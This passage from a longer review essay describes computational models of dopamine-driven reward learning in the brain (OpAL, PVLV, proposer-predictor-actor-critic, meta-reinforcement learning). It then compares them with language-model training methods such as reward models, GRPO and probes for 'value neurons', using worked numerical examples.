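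The division into learned and innate parts is harder to test. In a 2017 study, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised monkeys that never saw a face. The monkeys didn't develop the usual face areas in the cortex, although their visual cortex had a normal map of the visual field. This fits Byrnes's picture of a cortex with innate wiring and learned contents. But the monkeys also didn't look at faces more than at other things, which is a problem for a theory that relies on innate face detectors. However, an earlier study of monkeys raised in a similar way found that they did prefer faces, and newborn babies turn towards face-like patterns.

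The essay presents birdsong as an example of something like a thought assessor, but the comparison is only partly convincing because an assessor learns to predict a signal from the steering subsystem. Nobody has identified an innate signal that teaches the finch's brain what a good match sounds like.

Byrnes acknowledges that his account of friendship is mostly conjecture. He is very confident about the innate detectors and the assessors and fairly confident about the shift of attention, but he calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where the signal for "another person" is, though he guesses it is in the hypothalamus. Rats will free a trapped rat only if they are friendly towards it, which would fit his circuit. He notes that there could be a simpler explanation, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak.

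Byrnes suggests finding the missing signal by locating an innate detector for members of the same species, then recording from each region it connects to. The neurons carrying this signal should respond to the sight, sound and smell of another animal, and to a learned cue that one is about to appear. If silencing them stopped an animal from helping a companion but not from working for food, his account would have its first direct support.

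## Computational models that join the systems

When the woman from the office chooses where to have lunch, her stored values, habits, plans and memories may favour different places. Several computational models describe how the brain might combine these influences into one decision. In all of them, dopamine acts as a teaching signal, but they differ on what it teaches, and in one it also directly influences the choice.

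### Go and no-go pathways

In the striatum, output neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor form the direct or "go" pathway, which releases an action that the cortex has prepared. Those with the D2 receptor form the indirect or "no-go" pathway, which holds the action back. Dopamine excites D1 neurons and inhibits D2 neurons. Both classes become active when an animal moves, which complicates the classical view, based on these opposite effects, that dopamine simply promotes movement.

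*Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine* (Frank, 2025) describes a model that Frank and his colleagues have developed over two decades. In the model, the cortex generates a few candidate actions, and each has its own D1 and D2 neurons in the striatum. The D1 neurons accumulate evidence for the action while the D2 neurons accumulate evidence against it, so both are active during a choice. If the outcome is better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the D1 connections for the chosen action. If it is worse, a dip in dopamine strengthens the D2 connections. With practice, D1 neurons come to represent an action's benefits and D2 neurons its costs.

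A simplified version called OpAL, for opponent actor learning, has one critic and two actors:

change in go weight = learning rate × go weight × prediction error

change in no-go weight = learning rate × no-go weight × (−prediction error)

Each change is proportional to the weight itself, because neurons that are more active also learn more. Suppose both weights start at 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and every win gives an error of +0.4 and every loss an error of −0.4. A win then multiplies the go weight by 1.2 and the no-go weight by 0.8, and a loss does the reverse. After ten tries, the weights for four options might be:

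| Wins in ten tries | Go weight | No-go weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.13 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 2.75 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 4.13 |

In the full model, the errors shrink as the critic learns, so the weights level off. The go weights still clearly separate nine wins from eight and hardly separate two wins from one, while the no-go weights do the opposite. The dopamine level at the moment of choice determines how much each actor influences the decision, so someone with high dopamine should be good at choosing between two good options and bad at choosing between two poor ones. Someone with low dopamine should show the reverse.

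Experiments with Parkinson's patients, who have low dopamine, fit this prediction. According to Frank, dopamine medication makes people better at telling an option that is rewarded 80% of the time from one that is rewarded 60% or 70% of the time. It also makes them worse at telling a 20% option from a 30% or 40% one, which people with low dopamine do especially well. He says these results have been replicated more than ten times.

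The pattern appears even when people take the medication only after they have finished learning, so at least part of the effect must be on how they weigh what they already know. This fits the 2023 experiment in which L-DOPA changed men's choices without clearly changing how they learned. The medication may also change learning itself, by adding to the dopamine bursts and filling in the dips, but the medication studies are weaker evidence that dopamine drives learning than they first seemed.

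The evidence on learning is stronger in animals. In 2016 Eric Yttri and Joshua Dudman stimulated D1 or D2 neurons in mice just after movements that were faster or slower than usual. The mice then repeated the speeds that had been followed by D1 stimulation and shifted away from those followed by D2 stimulation. D1 stimulation after slow movements therefore made later movements slower, whereas it should have made them faster if D1 neurons simply promoted movement. Other experiments support a role for these neurons in the choice itself. For example, rodents that usually gambled picked the safe option when researchers stimulated their D2 neurons during the decision.

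OpAL also explains why people can prefer an option that loses money on average to one that earns it. In one context, people learn to choose an option that wins 75% of the time over one that wins 25% of the time. In another, they learn to choose an option that loses 25% of the time over one that loses 75% of the time. When they later compare options across contexts, they tend to prefer the one that loses 25% of the time to the one that wins 25% of the time. In OpAL, the actors learn which option to pick within a context, and only the critic learns what the option is worth. The option that loses 25% of the time turns out better than the critic's prediction for its context, so its go weight grows.

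A later version, OpAL\*, tracks how common rewards are and raises dopamine when they are plentiful. In simulations by Frank's group, it handled both rich and poor environments without retuning, unlike ordinary learners. Its advantage was largest when rewards were rare and there were many options.

Some findings count against the model. The two pathways are not fully separate, since D1 neurons also send branches into the indirect pathway, and some results from the nucleus accumbens don't show the expected opposition between them. Frank acknowledges both problems. In addition, slow learning hardly helped people avoid punished keys in Hitchcock and colleagues' experiment, though under the model, dopamine dips should have built up no-go weights for those keys.

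### Does dopamine motivate as well as teach?

If dopamine changes how an animal weighs costs and benefits, it affects behaviour now as well as later. Long and Masmanidis (2025), in *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, argue that its immediate effect is small. They accept that dopamine neurons fire around movements, but argue that, within a second or so, these signals do little to produce the movement and mainly help the animal learn what to do next time.

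Their best argument concerns the strength of artificial dopamine signals. In 2018 Luke Coddington and Dudman compared how strongly their stimulation and a natural reward activated dopamine neurons. Stimulation made mice move only when it was about five times as strong as the natural response, but at natural strength it still taught them to prefer the place where they had received it. Long, Masmanidis and their colleagues later found that dopamine clearly changed the firing of neurons in the striatum within a second only at three to four times the natural level. Many earlier reports that dopamine triggers movement may therefore have come from overstimulation.

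Silencing dopamine neurons avoids that problem. In one experiment, a cue predicted a reward, and mice licked a spout in anticipation. Silencing their dopamine neurons just after the reward greatly reduced this licking, as expected if the mice were no longer learning that the cue was worth responding to. Silencing the neurons while the mice were starting to lick had a much smaller effect. Silencing part of the motor cortex instead reduced licking more when it was done as the mice started to lick than when it was done just after the reward.

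The effect was small but not always zero, and in several other studies silencing dopamine neurons made animals less likely to start a movement. Long and Masmanidis accept this. They also accept that a minority of dopamine neurons might specialise in movement, and that silencing all dopamine neurons at once might not reveal them. A surprise drop of water may not produce the largest dopamine signal a mouse ever experiences, so what counts as "natural strength" depends partly on how it is defined.

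The disagreement with Frank is smaller than it looks, because he links learning to brief bursts and dips in dopamine and motivation to slower changes in its level. The rats that stopped eating after losing nearly all their striatal dopamine show that animals need some dopamine to act, but not that they need rapid signals. Long and Masmanidis cite a 2024 study in which animals could still move without rapid dopamine fluctuations. The evidence best supports a similar division, in which brief signals mostly drive learning and the background level drives motivation.

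Some apparent effects on movement are also effects of learning. When rodents receive a D2-blocking drug every day in the same place, they become slower each day, but only in that place. In Frank's model, the drug makes D2 neurons more excitable, so their connections strengthen, which makes the neurons even more excitable. Long and Masmanidis likewise expect the movement problems of Parkinson's disease to come mainly from lasting changes in connections.

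Dopamine ramps are the hardest case because they last for seconds, which falls between the two timescales. An experimenter could reproduce a ramp of natural size while a rat chooses between a small reward nearby and a large one behind a barrier. If Frank is right, the rat should be more likely to climb the barrier on that same trial, whereas if ramps only drive learning, its choice should change only on later trials.

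### Separate systems for cues and outcomes

OpAL needs a critic but gives little detail on how the brain builds one. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a critic made of two systems that learn separately. The model is called PVLV, for "primary value, learned value", and is pronounced "Pavlov".

The learned value system is mainly the amygdala. It learns which cues come before rewards and triggers a burst of dopamine when one appears. The primary value system is mainly the ventral striatum. It learns when to expect the reward and cancels the burst that the reward would otherwise cause. If the reward doesn't come, this system makes dopamine neurons pause through the lateral habenula, a small region that can inhibit them. Both systems use a form of the delta rule. Unlike a TD learner, neither passes value back from one moment to the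 one before.

This separation matters when the reward comes late. In the TD example with the tone and the juice, the errors at the two events always added up to 1. But when more than about four seconds separate a cue from its reward, dopamine neurons learn to respond to the cue and keep responding to the reward almost as strongly as before, even after long training. PVLV allows this because the amygdala drives the response to the cue, while the ventral striatum separately cancels the response to the reward. Suppose the amygdala has learned a value of 0.8 for the tone, but the ventral striatum can't predict well when the juice will arrive and cancels only 0.1 of the response to it. The bursts are then 0.8 at the tone and 0.9 at the juice, which add up to 1.7.

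A second puzzle is that an early reward causes a dopamine burst but no dip at the usual reward time. A TD learner that only counts the seconds since the cue should still show the dip. Mollick and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex maintains the expectation and drops it once the reward arrives. But their simulation doesn't include this step, and a TD learner whose state changes when it gets the reward wouldn't show the dip either.

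PVLV treats extinction, in which an animal stops responding to a cue that no longer brings reward, as new learning that leaves the old association in place. Both of the model's systems have opposed pathways like those for go and no-go. One pathway keeps the old association while the other learns an exception, such as "not in this room". This would explain why relearning is usually faster than learning the first time, why a single unexpected reward can bring back much of the old response, and why extinction depends strongly on the place where it happened.

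The model may also explain why rats respond differently to a lever that signals food. Some approach the lever, and others go to the place where the food will arrive. Mollick and colleagues attribute the first behaviour to the learned value system and the second to the primary value system.

Newer experiments support only part of this anatomy. In Campbell and colleagues' mice, silencing the nucleus accumbens strengthened the dopamine response to expected water, which fits the idea that the ventral striatum mainly cancels expected rewards. But it also weakened the response to a cue, so the ventral striatum seems to help produce the cue response that PVLV assigns to the amygdala. PVLV would also need more parts to explain the teleported mice, whose dopamine changed without a new cue or an outcome. It already has many more parts than the TD formula.

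### One decision in four steps

OpAL and PVLV largely leave out planning. In *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making*, Herd, Krueger and colleagues (2021) add two steps before the actor and critic to make a proposer-predictor-actor-critic model. In the lunch example, it is noon and the woman wants soup, but the café has just closed for building work.

1. *The proposer.* Her cortex takes in the situation and the goal and settles on a single plan, "go to the café". It does this quickly, using connections that earlier rewards have shaped.
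2. *The predictor.* Other parts of her cortex work out where the plan leads, which is to a locked door, and then what she would get there, which is no soup. Since this doesn't match her goal, the predicted value is 0.
3. *The actor.* Her basal ganglia weigh go against no-go for that value and reject the plan. The neurons that represented it become less active, so the proposer comes up with another plan, the canteen. The predictor expects soup there, the value is 1, and the actor accepts.
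4. *The critic.* She gets her soup. If the critic expected a reward of 0.7, the dopamine signal is +0.3, and it strengthens both the proposal and the decision to accept it. If the soup has run out, the signal is −0.7. The predictor doesn't learn from dopamine but from what actually happened.

The main simulation does not punish bad plans, so a failed plan produces a negative signal only because it falls short of the critic's expectation. Without that expectation, the actor would learn to accept every plan.

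Herd and colleagues simulated a task with ten situations, five plans and four goals. They left four of the 40 combinations of situation and goal out of training to test whether the model could handle new ones. They also tested versions with parts removed or changed. The table shows how often each version chose a plan that achieved its goal. Chance was about 32%.

| Version | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
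|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95.9% | 47.7% |
| Plans proposed at random | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| Predicts only value, not where the plan leads | 92.9% | 25.9% |
| Makes all its predictions in one step | 89.0% | 20.6% |
| No predictor | 69.9% | 21.1% |

Splitting the prediction into steps lets the model handle new combinations. It has learned separately that a plan leads to the canteen and that the canteen has soup, so it can combine them for a goal it has never had in that situation.

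More surprisingly, the full model did much worse on new combinations than the version with random proposals. By the end of training, its first proposal was right 74% of the time, and the actor had learned to accept the first proposal it received. With new combinations, the first proposal was right only 22% of the time, but the actor often accepted it anyway. Herd and colleagues suggest that this is how deliberate choices become automatic. The practised model is faster because it considers fewer plans. But it hasn't acquired a habit in the strict sense, because the proposer still takes the current goal into account.

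The most contentious claim is that people consider plans one at a time when a decision is new and complex. O'Reilly, Russin and Herd argue in *Computational models of motivated frontal function* that the basal ganglia are unlikely to have separate, already trained channels for options a person has never compared. Recordings from monkeys give the claim some support. While a monkey decided between two pictures, neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex represented the value of one and then the other, seldom both together. The simulated predictor behaves the same way, but Herd and colleagues designed it to, so the match doesn't test the model. They also concede that behaviour alone can hardly show whether people compare options one by one or all at once. Frank's model weighs actions in parallel but also lets the cortex switch back and forth between proposals, so a recording of alternating values doesn't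 clearly favour either account.

The simulation is also very small, with 975 artificial neurons and a task in which each plan always leads to the same result. The designers built in the two prediction steps, whereas a person has to discover how a problem divides up. The model has no way to determine when a prediction is worth the time.

### A slow learner that builds a fast one

OpAL, PVLV and Herd and colleagues' model all learn by changing connections. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang et al., 2018) proposes that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex until it can learn on its own through changes in its activity, while its connections stay the same.

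*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) sets out the three requirements. The learner must be a recurrent neural network, in which activity feeds back on itself and so carries information from one step to the next. A reinforcement learning algorithm must train it on a series of related tasks. The network must also receive its last action and the reward that followed as inputs.

Suppose a good cook moves back and forth between the café and the canteen. Lunch is good 80% of the time where the cook is working and 20% of the time at the other place. The woman doesn't know where the cook is today, so she gives each place a 0.5 probability of a good lunch. Then she has a bad lunch at the café. A delta-rule learner lowers the value of the café and leaves the canteen at 0.5. But someone who has lived through many of these moves knows that the cook is at the canteen with a probability of 0.8, so the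 chance of a good lunch there is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A network with enough practice on such problems can learn to use each result to update its expectations for both places, without being programmed to.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on many choices between two options and then froze their connections. Given a new pair of options, a frozen network tried both and settled on the better one about as efficiently as standard learning algorithms. It settled even faster if the two options' chances of reward had always added up to 1 in training.

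The frozen networks reproduced several findings that simpler models struggle to explain. People learn faster when the odds change often. A network did too, at learning rates orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its connections. This could explain why dopamine in Mah and colleagues' rats didn't vary with how fast the rats learned, since in this model the prefrontal network sets the faster rate. When only one of two targets brings juice at a time, monkeys' dopamine neurons also change their response to one target as soon as the other stops bringing juice. The model does the same because the expectation in its prediction error comes from the prefrontal network, which has learned the rule. For the same reason, a reward that someone clearly remembers should cause a smaller error, as Collins and Frank's EEG study suggested.

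In the two-step task, a network with its weights frozen chose as a planner would, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it. Its prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based learner (r² = 0.89) and did not match those of a model-free learner at all. If the brain works this way, dopamine can train a system to plan through learning that involves no planning. However, the result has the usual weakness of this task, which is that some model-free learners also look like planners in it.

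The psychologist Harry Harlow showed in 1949 that monkeys can learn how to learn. In each round, they chose between two new objects for six trials, and the same object always hid food. After much practice, they chose correctly from the second trial on. The networks learned to do this too, but only 14 of 50 reached the best performance, and the published learning curve shows only those 14.

In 2014 Colin Stopper and colleagues suppressed dopamine while rats received food from one lever, and the rats came to prefer that lever less. The standard interpretation is that the missing dopamine changed connections. In their last simulation, Wang and colleagues got a similar shift from a network with frozen connections that received the prediction error as an input. Dopamine could therefore change an animal's choices by carrying information about the outcome to the prefrontal cortex, without changing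 any connections. The simulation doesn't show that this happened in the rats, but it means that experiments of this type can't by themselves show what dopamine trains.

Recordings and interventions in animals now support the general idea. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) studied animals choosing between options when the better one kept switching. According to the summary in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), improvement across sessions relied on changes in connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on that region's activity. The model predicts this division between connection changes and activity.

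Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned a new rule about where to find rewards. The rats foraged in three patches, each with two reward ports. Staying in a patch used up its rewards, and leaving it let them recover. At first, a reward and a missed reward pushed prefrontal activity in opposite directions. Once the rats had learned the rule, the activity moved towards "leave this patch" after either result and reset on the way to the next one, before they found out what was there. Individual neurons carried about as much information about value as before, so the change was in how the population's activity unfolded over time.

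Neither result shows that dopamine does the training, which is the model's central claim. The most direct test would be to disrupt brief dopamine signals early in training, which Wang and colleagues predict would prevent model-based choice from developing. They also predict that inactivating the prefrontal cortex would remove the model-based part of the dopamine signal. Costa and colleagues' results from rats with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex fit this prediction only weakly. The model is also coarse. It treats the whole prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the striatum as one uniform network, and Wang and colleagues looked for similar patterns rather than a precise fit to the data.

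### What dopamine trains in each model

| Model | What dopamine trains | How the systems work together |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent pathways (OpAL) | Go and no-go connections in the striatum | The pathways compete over each action, and the dopamine level shifts the balance |
| PVLV | The predictions that later control dopamine itself | One system triggers bursts and the other cancels them |
| Proposer-predictor-actor-critic | The proposer and the actor, but not the predictor | They cooperate on one plan at a time, and practice makes the predictor matter less |
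| Meta-reinforcement learning | The connections of the prefrontal network | A slow learner teaches a fast one, whose estimates then shape the dopamine signal |

Much of this is compatible, since PVLV is about where the dopamine signal comes from and the other models are mainly about what it does. Herd and colleagues use a simplified PVLV as their critic, and their actor has go and no-go pathways. But O'Reilly helped develop both PVLV and the Herd model, and worked with Frank on early versions of the go and no-go account, so the agreement between these models isn't independent support. Reward is an input to all of them, and something like Byrnes's steering subsystem would have to supply it.

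The models differ most on how a practised animal adjusts when a familiar task changes. In OpAL, adjusting requires new changes in the striatum's connections. In meta-reinforcement learning, changes in prefrontal activity produce most of the adjustment, perhaps helped by the gating of working memory. Researchers could test this by training mice on hundreds of reversals, in which the better of two options switches, and then blocking changes in the striatum's connections without affecting its ongoing activity. If OpAL is right, the mice should fail to follow the next reversal. If Wang and colleagues' meta-reinforcement learning model is right, they should follow it almost as quickly as before but struggle to master a new kind of task.

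None of the models gives a central role to the learning process that best explained the errors people repeat in Collins's experiments, or to the action prediction errors in the tail of the mouse striatum. In all of them, a failure should never make an action more likely. Frank allows that strong connections within the cortex can produce practised responses without the basal ganglia, but he doesn't propose in his model that repetition alone builds those connections. Herd and colleagues' model would be the easiest to extend. If its proposer also learned from every plan the actor accepted, whatever the outcome, it would keep suggesting the old plan after the goal had changed. The actor would accept that plan only when there was no time to consult the predictor, much as people fall back on a practised response only when they have to answer quickly.

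## Human reward learning and language-model training compared

Those brain models leave out a rule that strengthens an action regardless of its outcome. Most of a language model's training uses a rule much like it. Training adds reward only later, after the network has learned to predict an enormous amount of text.

### From prediction to reward

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *pretraining*, it predicts each token in a huge collection of text and compares its prediction with the actual token. Suppose a sentence begins "The canteen serves", and the model gives "soup" a probability of 0.2 and "lunch" 0.5. If the next word is "soup", the error is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 for "soup" and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for "lunch". Training then adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections)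 to reduce such errors.

This is the same subtraction as in an action prediction error, and it also doesn't depend on whether the outcome was good. But a mouse forms habits from its own actions, while a model in pretraining learns from text that people wrote.

Many developers add a stage of *mid-training* on carefully chosen mathematics, science and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts its usual size at 100 to 500 billion tokens. *Post-training* comes next and usually starts with imitation, in which the model learns to predict examples of good answers, using the same rule as in pretraining.

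People can't read millions of answers, so reinforcement from human judgements needs a substitute for the human judges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict people's preferences. If the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1, the usual formula gives a 73% chance that a person would prefer the first. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

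AI systems can also do the judging. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes how the model's developers dropped the separate reward model. Instead, the model being trained judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement improves both its judging and its answers. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, that the document plays "a crucial role" in training.

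A simple program can often check results in mathematics and programming. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers relied on such checks because errors in a reward model could drown out the training signal. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers who train models for reasoning and agent work often skip human preferences entirely.

Training can continue after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's developers used it to train more than ten specialist models, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to match them. That model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of the relevant specialist. In Doya's terms this is supervised learning, because the specialist shows the model what would have been better. The single model therefore learns indirectly from the rewards given to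 the specialists.

### One update, with numbers

DeepSeek's researchers also developed a widely used method of reinforcement called GRPO, for group relative policy optimization. Suppose the prompt is "A canteen sold 14 soups at 3 euros and 9 sandwiches at 4 euros. How much did it take?" The model writes eight answers, and a program gives 1 to each answer that ends in 78 and 0 to the rest. GRPO then compares each reward with the group:

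advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the only choice that matters is whether to start by multiplying, which leads to the right answer, or by adding, which doesn't. The model multiplies 25% of the time, so two of the eight answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each answer then changes the tendency to multiply:

push = advantage × (1 if the answer multiplied, otherwise 0, minus the probability of multiplying)

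| Answers | Reward | Reward − average | Advantage | Push towards multiplying, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 that multiplied | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +1.30 |
| 6 that added | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | +0.14 |

The average push is +0.43 on multiplying and −0.43 on adding. With a step size of 0.1, this raises the probability of multiplying from 25% to about 26.7%.

The bracketed term in the second formula is again the action prediction error. Reinforcement multiplies it by the advantage, which is a rescaled reward prediction error. Pretraining is the special case where the advantage is always 1. Doya's rule for the actor has the same form.

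A correct answer counts for more when fewer of the answers are correct. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, and if seven had been right, each would have had an advantage of +0.38. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) therefore kept only prompts that its starting models solved some of the time. It made only 20 updates, each using 256 prompts with 16 answers per prompt.

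Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the size of the reward irrelevant, so a program that gave a reward of 10 for a right answer would produce the same advantages. Dopamine neurons in Tobler and colleagues' monkeys adjusted in a similar way to the range of juice amounts on offer.

### The comparison point by point

Each similarity in the table is mathematical (the same equation describes both systems), functional (different mechanisms do a similar job) or verbal (the two share only a name).

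| Point | Human brain | Language model | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Innate circuits, and goals that people adopt | Programs, human judges and AI judges | Function |
| One score or many signals | Different dopamine signals in different regions | Usually one score per answer | Function |
| Critic | Learned values | A critic network in some methods, a group average in GRPO | Mathematics with a critic network, function in GRPO |
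| Credit to each connection | Dopamine changes connections that were recently active | A calculation for every weight | Mathematics for one layer, function for deeper ones |
| Prediction and reward learning | Together, throughout life | Mostly in separate stages | Function |
| Whether choices decide what the learner sees next | Usually | Not in pretraining, partly in reinforcement | Function, in reinforcement only |
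| Learning after training | Continues for life | The weights normally stay fixed | Wording |

**Source of reward.** A program that checks a model's arithmetic is a little like an innate response to sugar, because both exist before learning starts. But food is worth less to someone who has just eaten, while a right answer earns a reward of 1 no matter how many the model has already given. A model that judges its own answers is more like a young finch, which learns the standard it judges its song by.

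A language model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score for all of them. The brain has separate signals for different pathways, and at least one of them does not seem to depend on reward. Some developers score individual steps. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) scores each step of a search by the change in an estimate of value, much like V(next) − V(now) in the TD formula.

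The brain's signal may also affect behaviour immediately. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that brief dopamine signals help drive an animal's response to a cue. Long and Masmanidis largely dispute this. GRPO calculates its advantage only after the model has finished an answer, so the advantage can't influence that answer.

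**Critic.** Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second large network to estimate the expected reward. This is an actor–critic design, and it commonly uses TD errors. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains that GRPO avoids the computation that network requires by using the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt instead. GRPO can do this because a model can answer the same prompt many times. The woman who eats at the café can't have today's lunch sixteen times from the same starting point, so she needs a stored value to compare it with.

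**How credit reaches each connection.** In the brain, a connection changes if it was active shortly before dopamine arrived. In a language model, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the probability of every token. For a network with a single layer, the result has the same form as Doya's rule. For deeper layers, backpropagation needs exact information about all the connections further on, and nobody has found a way for the brain to obtain it. The computer can also reconstruct everything the network did, so it can credit a token written thousands of tokens before the reward, while dopamine can only credit activity from about the last second.

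GRPO assigns credit to tokens much more crudely. As *A Brief Overview* (2026) notes, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless step in a right answer becomes more likely too. Comparing answers partly corrects this. Suppose one of the two right answers and five of the six wrong ones include a pointless step. The advantages of those six answers add up to 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so the step becomes less likely overall.

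**Prediction and reward learning.** In Zhong and colleagues' mice, the visual cortex learned from pictures with or without a reward, and animals keep learning in both ways throughout life. A language model does nearly all its predictive learning before reward learning, but developers can start reward learning earlier. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved partway through pretraining.

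**What the learner sees next.** In pretraining, the next sentence is the same whatever the model predicted. In reinforcement learning, each token the model writes becomes part of what it reads next, and a model that searches the web reads the results of its own searches. But developers still choose the prompts, so a model that fails on a prompt may well get it again. This gives the model some protection from the hot stove effect, in which one bad result can make a learner avoid an option permanently (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026, *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*). The model can still abandon a good approach to answering a prompt if that approach fails the first few times.

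**Learning after training.** If a user tells a model that it got a sum wrong, the model can do better for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change. It learns only in the sense that Wang and colleagues' frozen networks did, and the improvement usually ends with the conversation. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude "can lack persistent memory". Users' experiences can still influence a later model, since Anthropic lists feedback and data that users have agreed to share among the possible training material for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In people, a single lunch can change working memory, stored values, habits and memory for events as they go about their day.

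### A "sparse reward subsystem"

Some researchers have looked for value and prediction error inside language models. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report small groups of "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". A neuron here is one number in the list that each layer passes to the next.

To find the value neurons, the researchers defined the value of a partly written answer as the chance that the model would go on to get it right. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict this from the activity of one layer. They then kept only the probe inputs with the largest weights, and the neurons supplying those inputs are the value neurons. With less than 1% of the layer's neurons left, the probe predicted success about as well as before.

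Before the model had written anything, the predictions were only moderately good. Given one problem the model would solve and one it would fail, the probe scored the first higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Question length alone gave 62%, so the neurons may partly reflect simple signs of difficulty. By the end of an answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

For the dopamine neurons, the researchers stopped the model after each paragraph and had it finish the answer several times. If 2 of 10 attempts succeeded before a paragraph and 7 of 10 after it, the TD error for that paragraph was about +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors and removed inputs in the same way. One neuron's activity rose when the model found a key step and fell when it made a mistake. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured errors averaged only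 0.28 across layers, even though the researchers had left out paragraphs with errors smaller than 0.3. Still, when the probe picked the best of four possible continuations at each paragraph, three models solved 72% of problems on average, compared with 66% when the choice was random.

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero and gave the model 500 mathematics problems, of which it normally solved 75.2%.

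| Layer changed | Value neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 had little effect on factual recall scores. One rose from 42.6% to 46.2%, and another fell from 27.2% to 24.2%. The researchers took this as a sign that the neurons are specifically related to reward.

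The drop in mathematics seems too large if the neurons carry only an estimate of success. A model without that estimate should misjudge its chances but still be able to multiply, so the neurons probably also carry other information that the model needs. The recall result could simply reflect the shortness of recall answers. If the damage spoiled one token in 500, about 99% of five-token answers would escape it, but only 37% of 500-token answers would. Having the damaged model copy a long passage would help separate the effect of answer length from that of reasoning.

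Xu and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary. They note that a probe trained on other answers might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may simply be unusually active. They removed only value neurons, which disrupted the activity of a dopamine neuron in a later layer. Nobody yet knows what removing the dopamine neurons would do.

The study supports only a partial functional similarity between the model and the brain. Some of the model's neurons track quantities that the brain also tracks. But in the brain, a burst of dopamine changes connections, and mice will work to get one. The model's weights were fixed throughout these measurements, so activity in its "dopamine neurons" didn't train it. The researchers calculated the TD errors. Xu and colleagues say that the names are analogies and don't establish a biological correspondence.

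They also found that much of this structure existed before reinforcement learning. The top 1% of value neurons in a base model, which has only been pretrained, overlapped by 28% and 29% with the top 1% in two versions trained with reinforcement learning, compared with the 0.5% expected by chance.

### Does reinforcement select behaviour or create it?

Seth Herd has argued that pretraining gives a language model many potential behaviours and that reinforcement selects which of them it shows. His proposer-predictor-actor-critic model of human decisions similarly separates proposing a plan from accepting it. However, a language model uses the same weights for both, so reinforcing an answer also changes what the model will propose next time.

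*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes a behaviour the model can already reach more reliable, from creation, which extends what the model can reach. Researchers usually test for the difference by giving the base model many tries. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving it at least once in 64 independent tries.

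Several results support Herd. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. In the *Select and Improve* (2026) experiments, most of the gain came from choosing among ways of reasoning already in the pretraining data, and no new ones appeared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a case in which the same reinforcement greatly improved Qwen models but failed on Llama models, which had been trained on less text rich in reasoning.

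The best evidence against him comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a small model on an artificial language in which they could check every step. For example, the rules might allow it to replace "ae" with "c", and "bc" with "a". In the later task, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter, and a program checked only the format and the last letter. In the harder problems, the ordinary steps didn't fit within the permitted length.

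Even with 1,024 tries, the base model solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries. It began to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", a shortcut that did not appear in pretraining. These shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training. A model trained only to imitate its own successes improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it learned many invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar gain from reinforcement in a standard language model that simplified logic circuits.

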